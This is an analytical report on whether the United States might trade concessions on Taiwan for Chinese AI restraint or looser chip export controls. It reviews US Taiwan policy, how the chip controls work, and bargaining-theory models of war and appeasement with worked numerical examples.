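# Taiwan as a bargaining chip between the United States and China: concessions on Taiwan or continued AI chip controls

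## Taiwan policy, AI chips and the trades under discussion

Taiwan is a self-governing democracy of 23.3 million people, across a strait from mainland China. The People's Republic of China claims the island as its territory. The United States has no embassy there and no treaty to defend it, but it sells the island weapons and has for decades kept open the possibility of fighting for it. Taiwan's factories make most of the advanced chips used to train and run artificial intelligence (AI). Since October 2022, the United States has used export rules, called chip controls in this report, to keep the best of those chips away from China.

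These two policies now come up in the same talks. President Donald Trump and the Chinese leader, Xi Jinping, met in Beijing in May 2026, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November. The United States could offer China a Taiwan concession, meaning any change in US policy that Beijing wants on the island, and ask in return for AI restraint, a promise to limit how far or how fast China develops or uses advanced AI. Or it could refuse to make a concession and rely on limiting China's compute, the computing power for training and running AI systems. Judging either option requires knowing what Washington has promised so far, which is less than many people assume.

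### What Washington has and has not promised

The present arrangement dates from 1 January 1979, when the United States moved its diplomatic recognition from the Republic of China to the People's Republic in Beijing. The Republic of China's government had retreated to Taiwan in 1949 after losing a civil war. Beijing's "one-China principle" is that Taiwan is an inalienable part of China. Under its own "one-China policy", the United States recognises Beijing as the sole legal government of China but only "acknowledges" the Chinese position that Taiwan is part of China. The Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. "One-China" Policy and Taiwan* (2025), a briefing for members of Congress, stresses that acknowledging this position does not mean endorsing it.

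Three joint communiqués with Beijing set out the diplomatic side of the policy. In the Shanghai Communiqué of 1972, the United States said it did not challenge the view, common to Chinese on both sides of the strait, that Taiwan is part of China, and restated its interest in a peaceful settlement. The communiqué of December 1978 set the terms of recognition, and President Jimmy Carter's administration announced alongside it the end of the 1954 defence treaty. The communiqué of August 1982 matters most for a bargain because it already contains a concession on Taiwan. Beijing affirmed a policy of striving for peaceful reunification and, with that "in mind", Ronald Reagan's administration said it would not raise arms sales above their recent level and intended to reduce them gradually. Sales have since grown considerably. *The role of diplomacy in US management of cross-Strait relations*, a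 brief from the Washington think tank Brookings, attributes this mainly to Beijing's failure to honour its pledge. The two governments had agreed neither an end date for the sales nor a test of what counts as striving for peace, so each can accuse the other of breaking the deal.

Some members of Congress saw the break with Taipei as a betrayal, and in April 1979 Congress responded with the Taiwan Relations Act. The statute, *Public Law 96-8* (1979), declares any attempt to settle Taiwan's future by other than peaceful means, including boycotts and embargoes, to be "of grave concern to the United States". It directs the government to supply the arms Taiwan needs for its self-defence and makes it US policy to keep the capacity to resist force or coercion against the island. Congress left open whether the United States would use that capacity. The Congressional Research Service's *Taiwan* (2026)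 traces the US practice of not saying whether it would fight for Taiwan, which diplomats call strategic ambiguity, to that gap.

Presidents have handled the ambiguity differently. Joe Biden repeatedly said that he would defend Taiwan, while Trump declines to say whether he would (Chu and Julienne, *The U.S. Policy Toward Taiwan Beyond Donald Trump*, 2026). Neither position changed the law. The arms clause doesn't specify amounts or dates, so a president who delays a sale, as Trump has done with a $14 billion package, has a stronger legal case than one who announced an end to sales.

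The last part of the policy is the Six Assurances, which Reagan authorised his officials to convey to Taiwan's president in July 1982, during the talks on the third communiqué. The United States told Taipei that it had not agreed to set a date for ending arms sales, to consult Beijing about them beforehand, to mediate between Taipei and Beijing, to revise the Taiwan Relations Act or to take a position on sovereignty over Taiwan. It also said it would never press Taiwan to negotiate with Beijing.

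The Congressional Research Service's *President Reagan's Six Assurances to Taiwan* (2026) compares the three official texts of the assurances and finds that their tenses differ. In the version sent to Taiwan's president, five of the six describe what Washington *had not agreed to* in 1982, and only the last concerns the future. News reports often present the assurances instead as standing promises that the United States "would not" do such things. If a president agreed tomorrow to consult Beijing on arms sales, that would go against the intent of the text sent to Taiwan's president but not its literal wording. Congress has referred to the assurances in 11 laws since 2017 without resolving this ambiguity. A bill before the present Congress, the Six Assurances to Taiwan Act, would let Congress review any executive move to pause or end arms sales, negotiate with Beijing over them, or change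 the US position on sovereignty.

### "Does not support" and "opposes"

The smallest Taiwan concession under discussion is for the United States to say that it "opposes" Taiwan independence. American officials have long said only that it "does not support" independence. The Council on Foreign Relations, a New York think tank, traces that position from the 1982 communiqué to Bill Clinton's "three nos" of 1998, in which he declined to support two Chinas, Taiwan independence, or Taiwan's membership in international organisations that require statehood. George W. Bush used the word "oppose" for unilateral decisions "by either China or Taiwan", so his opposition applied equally to both.

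Beijing wants the United States to use the stronger word "oppose" and apply it only to Taiwan independence. It asked the Trump administration for this privately in 2025. At the White House on 24 September 2026, Xi publicly urged the United States to "adhere to the correct position of opposing Taiwan independence". Gan and Jiang, in *Xi Jinping pushes Trump to 'oppose' Taiwan independence in rare call*, describe this as his first public request to Trump on the matter.

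A government that does not support independence can still accept any outcome that both sides reach peacefully, including independence, but a government that opposes independence has ruled that outcome out and can hardly claim to take no position on Taiwan's final status. In The Straits Times' *China's Xi presses Trump to 'oppose' Taiwan independence in stark call*, Jennifer Welch, who worked on China and Taiwan at the National Security Council under Biden and Trump, says that opposing independence implies an active effort to contain the people Beijing regards as supporters of independence. *Opposing Taiwan Independence Would Increase Risks of War*, from the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, adds that none of Taiwan's sitting parties supports a declaration of independence. On this view, an American statement against one would answer a threat that does not exist and would help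 Beijing cast Taiwan as the side disturbing the peace. These are experts' forecasts of how Beijing would use the word "oppose", and nobody can test them unless Washington says it.

So far the United States has kept its old wording, that it "does not support" Taiwan independence. The day after the September summit, the US ambassador in Beijing said that Taiwan policy had not changed, according to Focus Taiwan's *U.S. Taiwan policy unchanged after Trump-Xi talks* (2026). In China's account of the Shenzhen meeting of 19 November, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Trump used the same wording. This was still a gain for Beijing, because the State Department had deleted the phrase from its Taiwan fact sheet in February 2025.

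### Beijing's position

The People's Republic has never governed Taiwan. It offers the island "one country, two systems", a form of autonomy under Beijing's sovereignty that no major Taiwanese party accepts. Xi says that China will strive for peaceful reunification but "will never promise to renounce the use of force". In a speech on 12 November 2026, he did not mention force and said that reunification "will certainly be realised". Taiwan's defence ministry detected 29 Chinese military aircraft on a joint patrol with warships around the island that same day, according to *China's Xi says Taiwan 'reunification' must happen as history cannot be stopped* (2026).

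Article 8 of China's 2005 *Anti-Secession Law*, in the translation that CSIS publishes, says the state shall use "non-peaceful means" if separatists bring about Taiwan's secession, if major incidents occur that would entail it, or if the possibilities for peaceful reunification are "completely exhausted". The last condition matters for any bargain because Beijing alone decides when it is met, regardless of what Taiwan does. An American statement against independence would therefore address Beijing's worry about secession but leave this ground for war in place. Brookings suggests that China could amend the law to renounce force as long as Taiwan does not seek formal independence. That would be a real concession, though China could later reverse the amendment.

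### From a design to a data centre

Taiwan would matter to Washington even if it made no chips, but AI has made it more important. US companies such as Nvidia usually design the chips used for AI. Nvidia owns no factory that could make them, so it sends its designs to a foundry, a company that makes chips for others. For the most advanced chips, the foundry is nearly always Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC).

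TSMC prints the circuits layer by layer onto silicon discs called wafers. For the finest layers it uses extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which only the Dutch company ASML makes. The share of usable chips on each wafer, called the yield, largely determines what a chip costs, and TSMC's skill at keeping it high is much of what rivals have found hard to copy. TSMC or a partner then packages the processor beside stacks of very fast memory, most of it from South Korea, so that data reaches the processor quickly enough to keep it busy. After testing, other firms build the packages into servers, which cloud and AI companies install by the thousand in data centres.

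Brookings puts Taiwan's share of world output at over 60% for all semiconductors and more than 90% for the most advanced. The Stimson Center's *All-In on AI* (2026) gives about 90% for advanced logic chips, which do the calculating. Both figures for advanced chips describe the island rather than TSMC, and they depend on how "advanced" is defined, though it would be hard to define it in a way that erased Taiwan's lead. Many Taiwanese believe the world's dependence on their chips protects them, and they call it the silicon shield.

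TSMC is also building in Arizona, where it has pledged $165 billion and has mass-produced 4-nanometre chips since late 2024. One of its six planned factories there was running as of May 2026. The Trump administration wants domestic plants to meet 40% of American demand for advanced chips by the end of its term. Taiwan's government has called that shift impossible, and Chu and Julienne do not expect the United States to become self-reliant in the medium term. American AI companies will therefore keep buying most of their chips from Taiwan, which China claims, for the next few years.

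### How the chip controls work

The controls the Commerce Department introduced between 2022 and 2024 limit the chips and chipmaking machines China can buy, and what factories in other countries may make for it.

For chips, the department needed a number that separates an AI processor from an ordinary one. It now uses total processing performance, or TPP: the trillions of operations that a chip can do each second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's A100, a standard training chip when the rules came out, does 312 trillion 16-bit operations a second, which gives

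312 × 16 = 4,992.

The Commerce Department's October 2022 rule set a limit of 4,800 on total processing performance (TPP), just below the score of Nvidia's A100, but applied only to chips that could also exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. Nvidia responded with versions for China that exceeded the performance limit but exchanged data more slowly than that, and sold them legally for about a year. In October 2023 the department dropped the data-speed test and added one for performance density, TPP divided by the area of the chip, so that buyers could not get round the limit with many small chips. Nvidia then designed the H20, which fell just under the new limits and had plenty of fast memory, a combination better suited to running finished models than to training new ones. In December 2024 the department restricted sales of that kind of memory too.

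A limit on chips alone would push China to make its own, so the October 2022 rule also restricted chipmaking equipment. American toolmakers need a licence to supply Chinese factories that make logic chips at roughly the 14-nanometre generation or finer, and American citizens need one to help such factories. The Netherlands and Japan, home to the other leading toolmakers, adopted their own limits in 2023. The Dutch company ASML has never shipped an extreme ultraviolet machine to China because the Dutch government has not licensed the export.

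Most of the chips in question do not enter the United States before they reach a customer, so Washington relies on the foreign direct product rule to control them. The rule extends US export law to chips made abroad with certain American technology, software or machinery, which every advanced foundry uses. TSMC therefore needs an American licence to make chips above the thresholds for Chinese customers, even though it is a Taiwanese company working in Taiwan. The controls thus work partly through Taiwan. A concession large enough to change who governs the island would also give China control of the most important factory subject to American export law. China might not get much out of the factory, since it would still need Dutch machines and American software to keep it running.

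Since 2025 Washington has both loosened and tightened its chip controls. It has licensed the sale to China of some chips that earlier rules would have blocked. But in mid-November 2026 the Commerce Department's export office released a rule aimed at a large gap in the controls. Exporters already needed licences to ship advanced chips to about 40 countries, and to companies headquartered in China wherever they operated, as Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026) explains. But a Chinese company could still rent time on another company's chips in a third country. The new rule requires exporters to get a licence for any data centre in the world that gives Chinese-headquartered companies access to more than 12 million TPP (total processing performance). TechCrunch estimates that this equals about 750 Nvidia H100 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips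 Abroad* (2026). National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) gave the expected start date as 19 November, the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen.

### Four trades that are easy to confuse

The debate over "trading Taiwan for chips" involves at least four options, including no bargain at all, though people talk about it as a single bargain. An argument for or against one option often fails for another.

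| Trade | What the United States gives and China gets | What China gives and the United States gets | How easily each side can take its part back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwan concession for AI restraint | New wording, fewer or later arms sales, or an end to the readiness to defend Taiwan | A limit on how far or how fast China develops or uses advanced AI | US: wording in a day, arms deliveries over years, an abandoned defence perhaps never. China: quickly, by resuming the work |
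| Looser chip controls for calm in the strait | Licences for faster chips or better equipment | Fewer patrols and drills, less pressure on Taipei | US: it can refuse new licences but cannot recall delivered chips. China: patrols can resume within a day |
| Taiwan concession for trade goods | New wording, fewer or later arms sales, or an end to the readiness to defend Taiwan | Soybean purchases, rare-earth exports | US: wording in a day, arms deliveries over years, an abandoned defence perhaps never. China: at the next order or export licence |
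| No trade | Nothing; the controls stay and Taiwan gets arms | Nothing; China stays free to build AI and to press Taiwan | Either side can change course later, from whatever position it then holds |

The United States could trade a concession on Taiwan for AI restraint and still keep every chip control in force. The terms could range from saying it "opposes" Taiwanese independence in return for a hotline on AI accidents, to ending its defence of Taiwan in return for a cap on how large a model China may train. At the Shenzhen meeting, according to Xinhua, Xi asked for cooperation on the safety risks of AI and, in his next remark, for the United States to "do the right thing" on Taiwan, but he did not make either depend on the other. He had come a little closer to linking them in September, when he said that prudence over Taiwan would lay a foundation for "strategic cooperation" in general.

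Loosening chip controls in return for calm would leave US policy on Taiwan unchanged. Taiwan would gain if the deal held, while the United States would give up some of its advantage in computing power. Calm is hard to define, however, when Chinese aircraft fly around the island on the day of a conciliatory speech. Brookings, writing about assurances rather than chips, suggests a step that outsiders could verify. China could again hold its exercises on its own side of the strait's centreline, which it tacitly observed from 1999 to 2019.

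The trade that most worries people in Washington is softer US support for Taipei in exchange for economic gains, and it does not involve AI. Geo News' *Xi calls for regular military dialogue with US to prevent crisis* (2026) reports that Asian allies and some Republicans fear Trump might make such a trade. Marco Rubio, the secretary of state, denied this in October 2025, saying that nobody was contemplating favourable trade terms "in exchange for walking away from Taiwan". Chu and Julienne found no evidence of such an intention in February 2026. In May, after both statements, Trump called the held arms package "a very good negotiating chip" but did not say what he hoped to get for it. Rubio's denial also did not rule out concessions well short of walking away, such as a delayed arms sale or a change in the wording of US policy.

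China dominates the supply of rare earths, minerals used in missiles and mobile phones. Gan and Jiang write that rare earths have helped limit further American export controls. China can therefore use them to get some easing of the chip controls without bringing Taiwan into the negotiations.

Any deal would have to be better than making no trade, under which policy still changes, as the November rule and an $11 billion arms package in December 2025 show. Reversibility matters a great deal in that comparison, and it is less clear-cut than the table suggests. A president can withdraw a statement about independence the next day, but its effect on people in Taiwan may last longer. Brookings warns that pessimism about American support could weaken their backing for a larger defence budget and their will to fight. Chips already shipped would keep working for years after the licences stopped. If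 China took Taiwan while a deal was in force, no later administration could reverse the concession.

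## What bargaining theory says about trading over Taiwan

Whether a trade over Taiwan would be better than no trade depends on what China and the United States could each gain by fighting, and on what each would do after receiving the other's concession. Political scientists have built formal models of both questions since the 1990s. The models leave out much of what makes Taiwan unusual, including the 23 million people who live there, and they don't estimate how likely a war is. But they help identify the assumption that an argument for or against a Taiwan concession depends on.

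### The bargaining range

War destroys lives, money and equipment. Two governments that could foresee roughly how a war would end should therefore both do better by agreeing to a similar outcome without fighting. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon showed that under very broad conditions there are settlements that both sides prefer to war, and asked what stops leaders from reaching one.

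To apply his model to Taiwan, put everything in dispute on a scale from 0, the outcome Washington likes best, to 1, the outcome Beijing likes best. Let p be China's chance of winning a war in which the winner takes everything. Suppose that p is 0.5 and that the war would cost China 0.2 and the United States 0.15, in the same units. China can then expect 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.30 from fighting, and it will refuse any settlement that gives it less. The United States can expect 0.5 − 0.15 = 0.35, so it will let China's share rise as far as 0.65 before it prefers to fight:

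p − China's cost ≤ China's share ≤ p + the US cost

0.30 ≤ China's share ≤ 0.65

The settlements between 0.30 and 0.65 make up the bargaining range, the set of peaceful outcomes that both sides prefer to war. Its width is the sum of the two sides' costs of war, so anything that raises either side's cost widens it. One way to understand the silicon shield is that a war that wrecked Taiwan's chip factories would hurt both countries, which leaves more room for a settlement. The numbers here and in the worked examples below are illustrations, not estimates.

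China and the United States have not fought over Taiwan since 1979. In the model, the simplest explanation is that the present arrangement lies inside the bargaining range. If it still does, Washington doesn't need to concede anything to keep the peace, and a concession on Taiwan would have to be in return for something else, such as AI restraint. But the range moves with p, China's chance of winning. If p rose to 0.7, China's minimum would rise to 0.50, and an arrangement worth 0.40 to Beijing would no longer satisfy it. Much of the disagreement between people who would concede and people who would hold firm is about whether the present arrangement has fallen below China's minimum or soon will.

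Fearon found two reasons why governments might fail to reach a settlement that both prefer to war. The first is private information. Each side knows its own strength and resolve better than the other does, and has a reason to exaggerate them. The second is a commitment problem, in which a deal fails because one side would later gain by breaking it.

When the other side has private information about its minimum, the government making the offer must choose between offering enough to avoid war and offering less at some risk of war. Suppose Washington thinks China's minimum is probably 0.30 but sees a one-in-five chance that China is stronger than it looks, with p at 0.7 and a minimum of 0.50. Offering 0.50 avoids war and leaves the United States with 0.50. Offering 0.30 leaves it with 0.70 if China accepts and a war worth 0.15 if China refuses, an average of 0.59. A rational government therefore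 makes the lower offer and accepts a 20% risk of war. Beijing can't remove the risk by announcing that its minimum is 0.50, because a weaker China would announce the same thing.

Better information does not always help, though. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, gives the example of Britain in the 1930s, which made growing concessions to Hitler while unsure how much he wanted. As Britain learned more, it became convinced that it could not satisfy him, and it went to war knowing more than it had at Munich. American officials who used small concessions to find out what Beijing wants might also learn that no offer acceptable to Washington would be enough.

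Fearon's conditions also can't be used to predict a particular war. *War Is in the Error Term* argues that they are necessary for war but not sufficient, and compares explaining a single war to explaining why a tossed coin came up heads.

### Whether Taiwan can be divided

Fearon accepted in 1995 that an indivisible object could in principle leave no settlement that both sides prefer to war, but he doubted that this happens often, because governments can usually bring in other issues or pay compensation. Some people nonetheless conclude from Beijing's one-China principle that there is nothing to bargain over, since China either governs the island or does not.

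Powell rejects the indivisibility argument even in principle. Suppose that the island can't be divided, that each side has an even chance of winning it in a war, and that war would destroy a fifth of its value. Each side could then expect 40% of the island's current value from a war, but 50% from a coin toss. Nobody proposes to settle Taiwan's future with a coin toss, partly because the loser would refuse to honour the result. The obstacle is therefore a commitment problem rather than indivisibility, because neither side can bind itself to carry out a settlement that both prefer to war.

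The claim also conflates Taiwan's sovereignty with American policy towards Taiwan. Sovereignty may well be indivisible, but Washington can change its policy by degrees, by altering a verb in a statement, the number of missiles in an arms package, the year of their delivery or its readiness to fight. Washington and Beijing bargained over arms sales in 1982 without settling who owns the island. Indivisibility does limit how far a small concession can satisfy Beijing. If Beijing wants American policy to change only so that it can one day govern Taiwan, a small concession does little for it except as a step towards the next one.

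Indivisibility may also be a fact about politics in Beijing more than about the island. The simple model treats each country as a single decision-maker, but Powell also works out what happens when a leadership fears losing power at home. With even odds and a war that destroys a fifth of what is at stake, a united China would settle for 0.4, and the United States would let it have up to 0.6. Now suppose that leaders who compromise have a 60% chance of staying in power, that leaders who win a war have a 90% chance, and that leaders who fall get nothing. Their own minimum rises to

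0.4 × 0.9 ÷ 0.6 = 0.6,

which shrinks the bargaining range to a single point. A slightly larger gap between the two chances would close it altogether, although China as a country would still be better off with peace. An American concession that a Chinese leader could present at home as a victory would work against this effect, by making compromise safer for him. Concessions of wording might do that cheaply.

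### When one concession strengthens the next demand

Unlike most things governments bargain over, such as soybean tariffs, territory often affects who would win a war. A state that gives up territory may later face a stronger opponent who can demand more. *Bargaining Over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power* (Fearon 1996) models this problem.

Taiwan may be an object of this kind for two reasons. It lies between Japan and the Philippines, in the chain of islands that separates China's coastal waters from the open Pacific, so bases there would help whichever navy held them. It also has the chip factories. Even if China could not keep them running without foreign machines and software, it could cut off American AI companies' supply of chips, which would matter because the model is about relative power.

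A small extension of the first example shows what follows. Let x be the share that China already holds, starting from nothing, and let each concession raise its chance of winning to

p = 0.5 + kx,

where k measures how much a concession strengthens China. War still costs China 0.2, so the least it will accept is 0.3 + kx. Suppose that it always demands this new minimum and that the United States always grants it.

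| How much a concession strengthens China | 1st demand | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th | Where the demands end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| k = 0.4 | 0.30 | 0.42 | 0.47 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| k = 0.8 | 0.30 | 0.54 | 0.73 | 0.89 | Everything | Everything |

The demands settle where x = 0.3 + kx, which gives x = 0.3 ÷ (1 − k). At k = 0.4, each demand adds less than the one before, and the demands settle at half. At k = 0.8, the additions also shrink, but too slowly for the demands to stop short of the whole. The dividing line is k = 0.7, where x reaches 1. Concessions lead to a stable settlement below that value, but above it the first concession leads step by step to the loss of everything, even though the United States never faces a single demand that seems worth a war.

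The formula needs correcting because, after the third demand at k = 0.8, it gives China a chance of winning above 1, which is impossible. One can read the excess as a reduction in China's losses from a war it is already sure to win. If those losses instead stayed at 0.2 whatever China held, the minimum it would accept would stop rising at 0.80. But the United States would by then be certain to lose a war, so it would rather give up the last fifth than fight for it.

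The example also assumes that both sides are short-sighted. China asks only for what would satisfy it today, and the United States doesn't consider what a concession will lead to. In Fearon's working paper, both states look ahead. In every round, one state proposes a division and the other accepts it or fights, knowing how each answer will affect later rounds. Fearon proved that the two never fight if they can divide the object finely enough and p rises smoothly with the share held. Instead, the state under pressure concedes small slices over time, a pattern known as salami tactics.

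When both sides look ahead, China can demand much less in each round. Suppose that each side values the next round at 90% of the present one, that war would cost the United States 0.15, and that China makes the proposals. If Taiwan had no effect on military power, China could demand a share 0.015 larger than its chance of winning and would then stop. If its chance of winning always equalled its share, it could demand only 0.0015 more in each round, because the United States would resist harder when its future strength was at stake. But China could keep making such demands until it had everything, which would take more than 300 rounds from an even division.

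In Fearon's version, the demands stop if the slope is below 1, meaning that a concession raises China's chance of winning by less than the size of the concession. With the same costs and a slope of 0.5, they would end at 0.53, close to an even split. He adds that slopes between great powers should be low if nuclear weapons favour the defender among them, as many scholars think. That supports conceding, at least on matters that do not change the military balance in the strait.

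The assumption of smoothness fits Taiwan poorly. Fearon's examples of where it fails are mountains, rivers and fortified borders, where crossing one line brings a sudden military advantage, and a strait is a similar barrier. Changes in wording, or a year's delay in arms, may raise China's chances in a war a little. If the United States gave up its readiness to defend the island, those chances might rise sharply. War can then occur in the model, because the United States would rather fight while its odds are good than concede and face China's demands later. Both countries would be better off if China could credibly promise not to use its new advantage, but it has no way to do so.

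According to Powell's correction of this result, how large the jump must be to cause war depends on who makes the proposals. If China is dissatisfied and makes the proposals, a jump of any size can bring war, provided both sides care enough about the future. If the United States makes the proposals and war destroys a fifth of what is at stake, the jump must be at least 0.2 ÷ 0.8 = 0.25 to make war certain. Powell considers jumps that large less plausible.

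The value of k depends on the concession. An American statement that it "opposes" Taiwanese independence has a low k, unless it weakens Taiwan's will to arm itself, as Brookings fears. Halting arms sales has a higher k, which grows as the island's weapons age. Charles Glaser's proposed grand bargain, in which the United States would end its commitment to defend Taiwan in return for Chinese concessions elsewhere, has the highest k of the three.

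If the island really is indivisible, small concessions are impossible. Fearon also analyzed this case and found that when only a few settlements are possible and both states are patient, neither will make a concession because any concession would be large. The existing arrangement stays in place as long as both sides prefer it to war, and war follows as soon as one of them does not. This describes the past half-century in the strait rather well. It also implies that the existing arrangement offers no protection against a shift in power.

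### Fighting before the balance shifts

A state that expects to be weaker later may start a preventive war while its odds are still good. Powell shows that this can happen even when both sides know everything about each other's strength and would be better off with peace.

The reasoning works with only two periods. Suppose that controlling everything in dispute is worth 1 in each period, and that China would win a war with probability p₁ now and p₂ later. If it fights now, it expects 2 × p₁ minus the cost of the war. The most the United States can offer it now is everything, which is worth 1. In the second period the United States will be stronger and will offer only China's minimum, which is p₂ minus the cost of the war. It may promise more today, but it will have no reason to keep that promise. If the war costs China the same in either period, the cost cancels out, and China fights now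 if

2 × p₁ > 1 + p₂.

If p₁ is 0.6 and China expects its chance to fall to 0.1, the left side is 1.2 and the right side is 1.1, so China fights. If it expects its chance to fall only to 0.3, the right side is 1.3, so it waits. The two sides are equal when the expected later chance is 0.2.

China would fight over smaller shifts if the future were longer. Powell's own version of the model has no last period. In it, a patient state that makes the offers fights if the fall in its chance of winning, multiplied by the share of value that survives a war, is larger than the share the war destroys. If war destroys a fifth of the value, the state fights over any fall of more than 0.25. By that test, China would also fight over the drop from 0.6 to 0.3, because it would face an endless run of weak periods rather than one.

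Advanced AI could produce a drop like this. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) lists the ways people expect a large AI lead to help the United States: new weapons, devastating cyberattacks and, on the most extreme view, an escape from nuclear deterrence. Some analysts worry that AI could find China's submarines and mobile missile launchers. But *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites a later argument by Fearon that countermeasures would defeat such detection even if the AI were far more intelligent than people.

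The model's prediction depends on Beijing's own estimate of p₂. Patell and Guest give several reasons why that estimate might stay moderate. Chinese leaders may doubt that AI can bring such dominance, that the United States is about to achieve it, or that Washington would use it to threaten China's survival. They may also expect to catch up. Analysts disagree widely about how likely a preventive war over AI is. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* treats the commitment problem as the larger of two significant sources of risk, while other analysts whom Patell and Guest cite consider such a war improbable. Whether the chip controls have made an attack on Taiwan more likely is a separate question that requires evidence about Chinese decisions.

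Washington could raise p₂ by selling China more chips or by limiting its own lead. One objection to Powell's argument is that states can bargain over the shift in power itself, as when a rising state gives up a weapons programme to reassure its neighbours. A verifiable American limit on AI development would be a concession of that kind. Both steps have drawbacks. Advanced chips, too, influence future bargaining power, so if selling them raised p₂ from 0.1 to 0.3, the sales would remove China's reason to fight now but raise the minimum it could insist on later by 0.2.

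Lowering p₁, China's present chance of winning, would also work. With p₂ at 0.1, China stops preferring war once p₁ falls below 0.55, so weapons that reached Taiwan soon and made an invasion slightly harder would have as much effect as a sizeable change in chip policy. Weapons promised for delivery many years from now could have the opposite effect, since they lower p₂ without lowering p₁.

This makes trading a Taiwan concession for Chinese AI restraint look riskier than its supporters might expect. Fewer arms for Taiwan would raise p₁, and Chinese restraint that widened the American lead would lower p₂. Suppose that p₁ is 0.5 and p₂ is 0.4 before the deal. China would get 1.0 from fighting and 1.4 from waiting, so it waits. If the deal moved p₁ to 0.65 and p₂ to 0.2, China would get 1.3 from fighting and only 1.2 from waiting. China would more likely break its promise on AI than start a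 war, but that would also defeat the purpose of the deal. The danger disappears if both countries accept the same limits, or if the restraint concerns safety and has little effect on power.

This problem is worse if Taiwan is indivisible. In the example, the United States keeps the peace by giving China everything for one period, which it could hardly do with the island. A smaller concession in the first period would leave China more willing to fight. If the most that Washington could offer in that period were worth 0.5, China would fight whenever 2 × p₁ exceeded 0.5 + p₂, so even the fall from 0.6 to 0.3 would be enough to cause a war.

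Holding firm also requires continued military spending, which the examples so far leave out. Powell notes that most models include the losses from fighting but not the spending needed to deter an attack year after year. When he adds that spending, at least one patient state prefers war if war would destroy a smaller share of resources than both sides must spend on their forces indefinitely. He quotes President Dwight Eisenhower, who worried in 1953 that the endless cost of deterring the Soviet Union might drive the United States to war or dictatorship. Eisenhower kept funding deterrence, and the war did not happen. A war between nuclear powers over Taiwan would probably destroy so much that this reason for fighting is weak, but the potential savings are still an argument for a settlement that would let both sides spend less on their forces.

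### Linking Taiwan to AI

Issue linkage means making agreement on one issue depend on agreement on another. It can produce a deal when neither issue could be settled alone, if each side values what it receives more than what it gives up. Suppose the United States values Chinese AI restraint at 60 and what it would concede on Taiwan at 40. The exchange appears to leave the United States better off by 20.

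That holds only if China keeps its promise. If the United States makes its concession for good and China keeps its side with probability q, the United States gains on average when

60 × q > 40,

so q must be above two thirds. A deal with a 60% chance of success would lose 4 on average, despite offering more than it costs.

The threshold falls if the United States can take its concession back. If it could recover half the loss after a Chinese breach, a better than even chance that China would keep its promise would be enough. If it could recover everything, any chance would be enough. Washington could reverse a change of wording far more easily than a decision to stop defending Taiwan, so a Chinese promise that was equally likely to be kept could justify a small concession but not a large one, even if China offered proportionately more for the large one.

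The two sides could also divide the exchange into steps. If they traded ten concessions worth 4 each for ten acts of restraint worth 6 each, the United States would lose only 4, instead of 40, if China broke the deal in the first round. This works well for goods that governments can deliver and count, but less well here, because ten small concessions on Taiwan can add up to a shift in power and nobody yet knows how to count acts of AI restraint with much confidence.

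Another article by Fearon, *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, divides any such deal into two phases. Governments first bargain over the terms and then play a repeated game in which each can cheat. Other theorists had concluded that cooperation is easier when governments care more about the future, because cheating today would cost them the benefits of later rounds. Fearon argues that such governments also bargain harder, because they will have to live with the terms for longer. Any AI agreement strong enough to last might therefore take the longest to negotiate, while AI changes from month to month.

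Linking Taiwan to other issues partly answers the claim that the island is indivisible. Beijing need not accept a fraction of Taiwan if it can receive chips, trade or American limits on AI instead. But a Chinese leadership that values Taiwan above anything it could be offered would not give up its claim in exchange for these concessions. It may still accept them in return for waiting, which it can agree to one year at a time.

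### Conceding in one place to hold others

The usual objection to conceding anything is that it damages one's reputation. If the United States yields over Taiwan, other governments may conclude that it will yield elsewhere. Economists worked out this logic in 1982 using the example of a chain store with branches in many towns. Fighting a rival in the first town loses the store money but may persuade rivals in the other towns to stay away.

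Treisman (2004), in *Rational Appeasement*, adds that a country can run out of the resources it needs to fight. Suppose a country has enough forces for one major war and faces two challengers. Fighting the first would show resolve but leave too little to stop the second, while yielding would preserve the forces that deter the second. A determined government would then yield as readily as a timid one, so other governments would learn little about its resolve when it yields. Treisman calls this "rational appeasement" and finds that the resources lost by fighting often outweigh the gain in reputation.

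Treisman's premise is reasonable, because American forces are finite and Washington has commitments in Europe, the Middle East, Korea and the Taiwan Strait. But his argument applies less well to Taiwan. It works best when a state yields to a minor challenger in order to deter a greater one, and China is the strongest challenger the United States has. If Washington gave up Taiwan's defence, it would want most of the ships, aircraft and missiles it saved for deterring China elsewhere, and China would by then hold a better position. Rational appeasement could justify yielding to other challengers in order to hold Taiwan at least as easily as it could justify yielding Taiwan in order to deter them.

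It fits smaller concessions better. Delaying an arms package might free missiles that American forces need immediately, and governments that knew about the shortage would have less reason to see the delay as weakness. They would have more reason to if the president had called the package a bargaining chip.

Governments can also concede to gain time. *Wishful Thinking or Buying Time?*, an article on British policy in the 1930s, defines appeasement as sustained and unequal concessions meant to avoid war "at least in the short term". Time helps the side whose power is growing. If American AI is pulling ahead, a small, reversible concession that postponed a crisis by five years could leave the United States much stronger by then. But in the preventive-war model, the same conditions give China a reason not to wait. A concession made to gain time works only if Beijing fails to see its purpose or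 expects to use the time better than Washington.

If Taiwan is indivisible, the reputational stakes rise, because a government that gave up the island could not show its resolve by defending the rest, as it could after a partial concession. Its allies would have to judge whether it would stand by them by whether their own situations resembled Taiwan's.

### Ambiguity towards Beijing and Taipei

The models so far have two players, but strategic ambiguity involves a third, Taiwan. Washington has wanted to deter China from attacking and to deter Taiwan from provoking an attack by declaring independence. The political scientists Brett Benson and Emerson Niou modelled the American commitment as a game among the three governments, in which a promise strong enough to stop Beijing may embolden Taipei.

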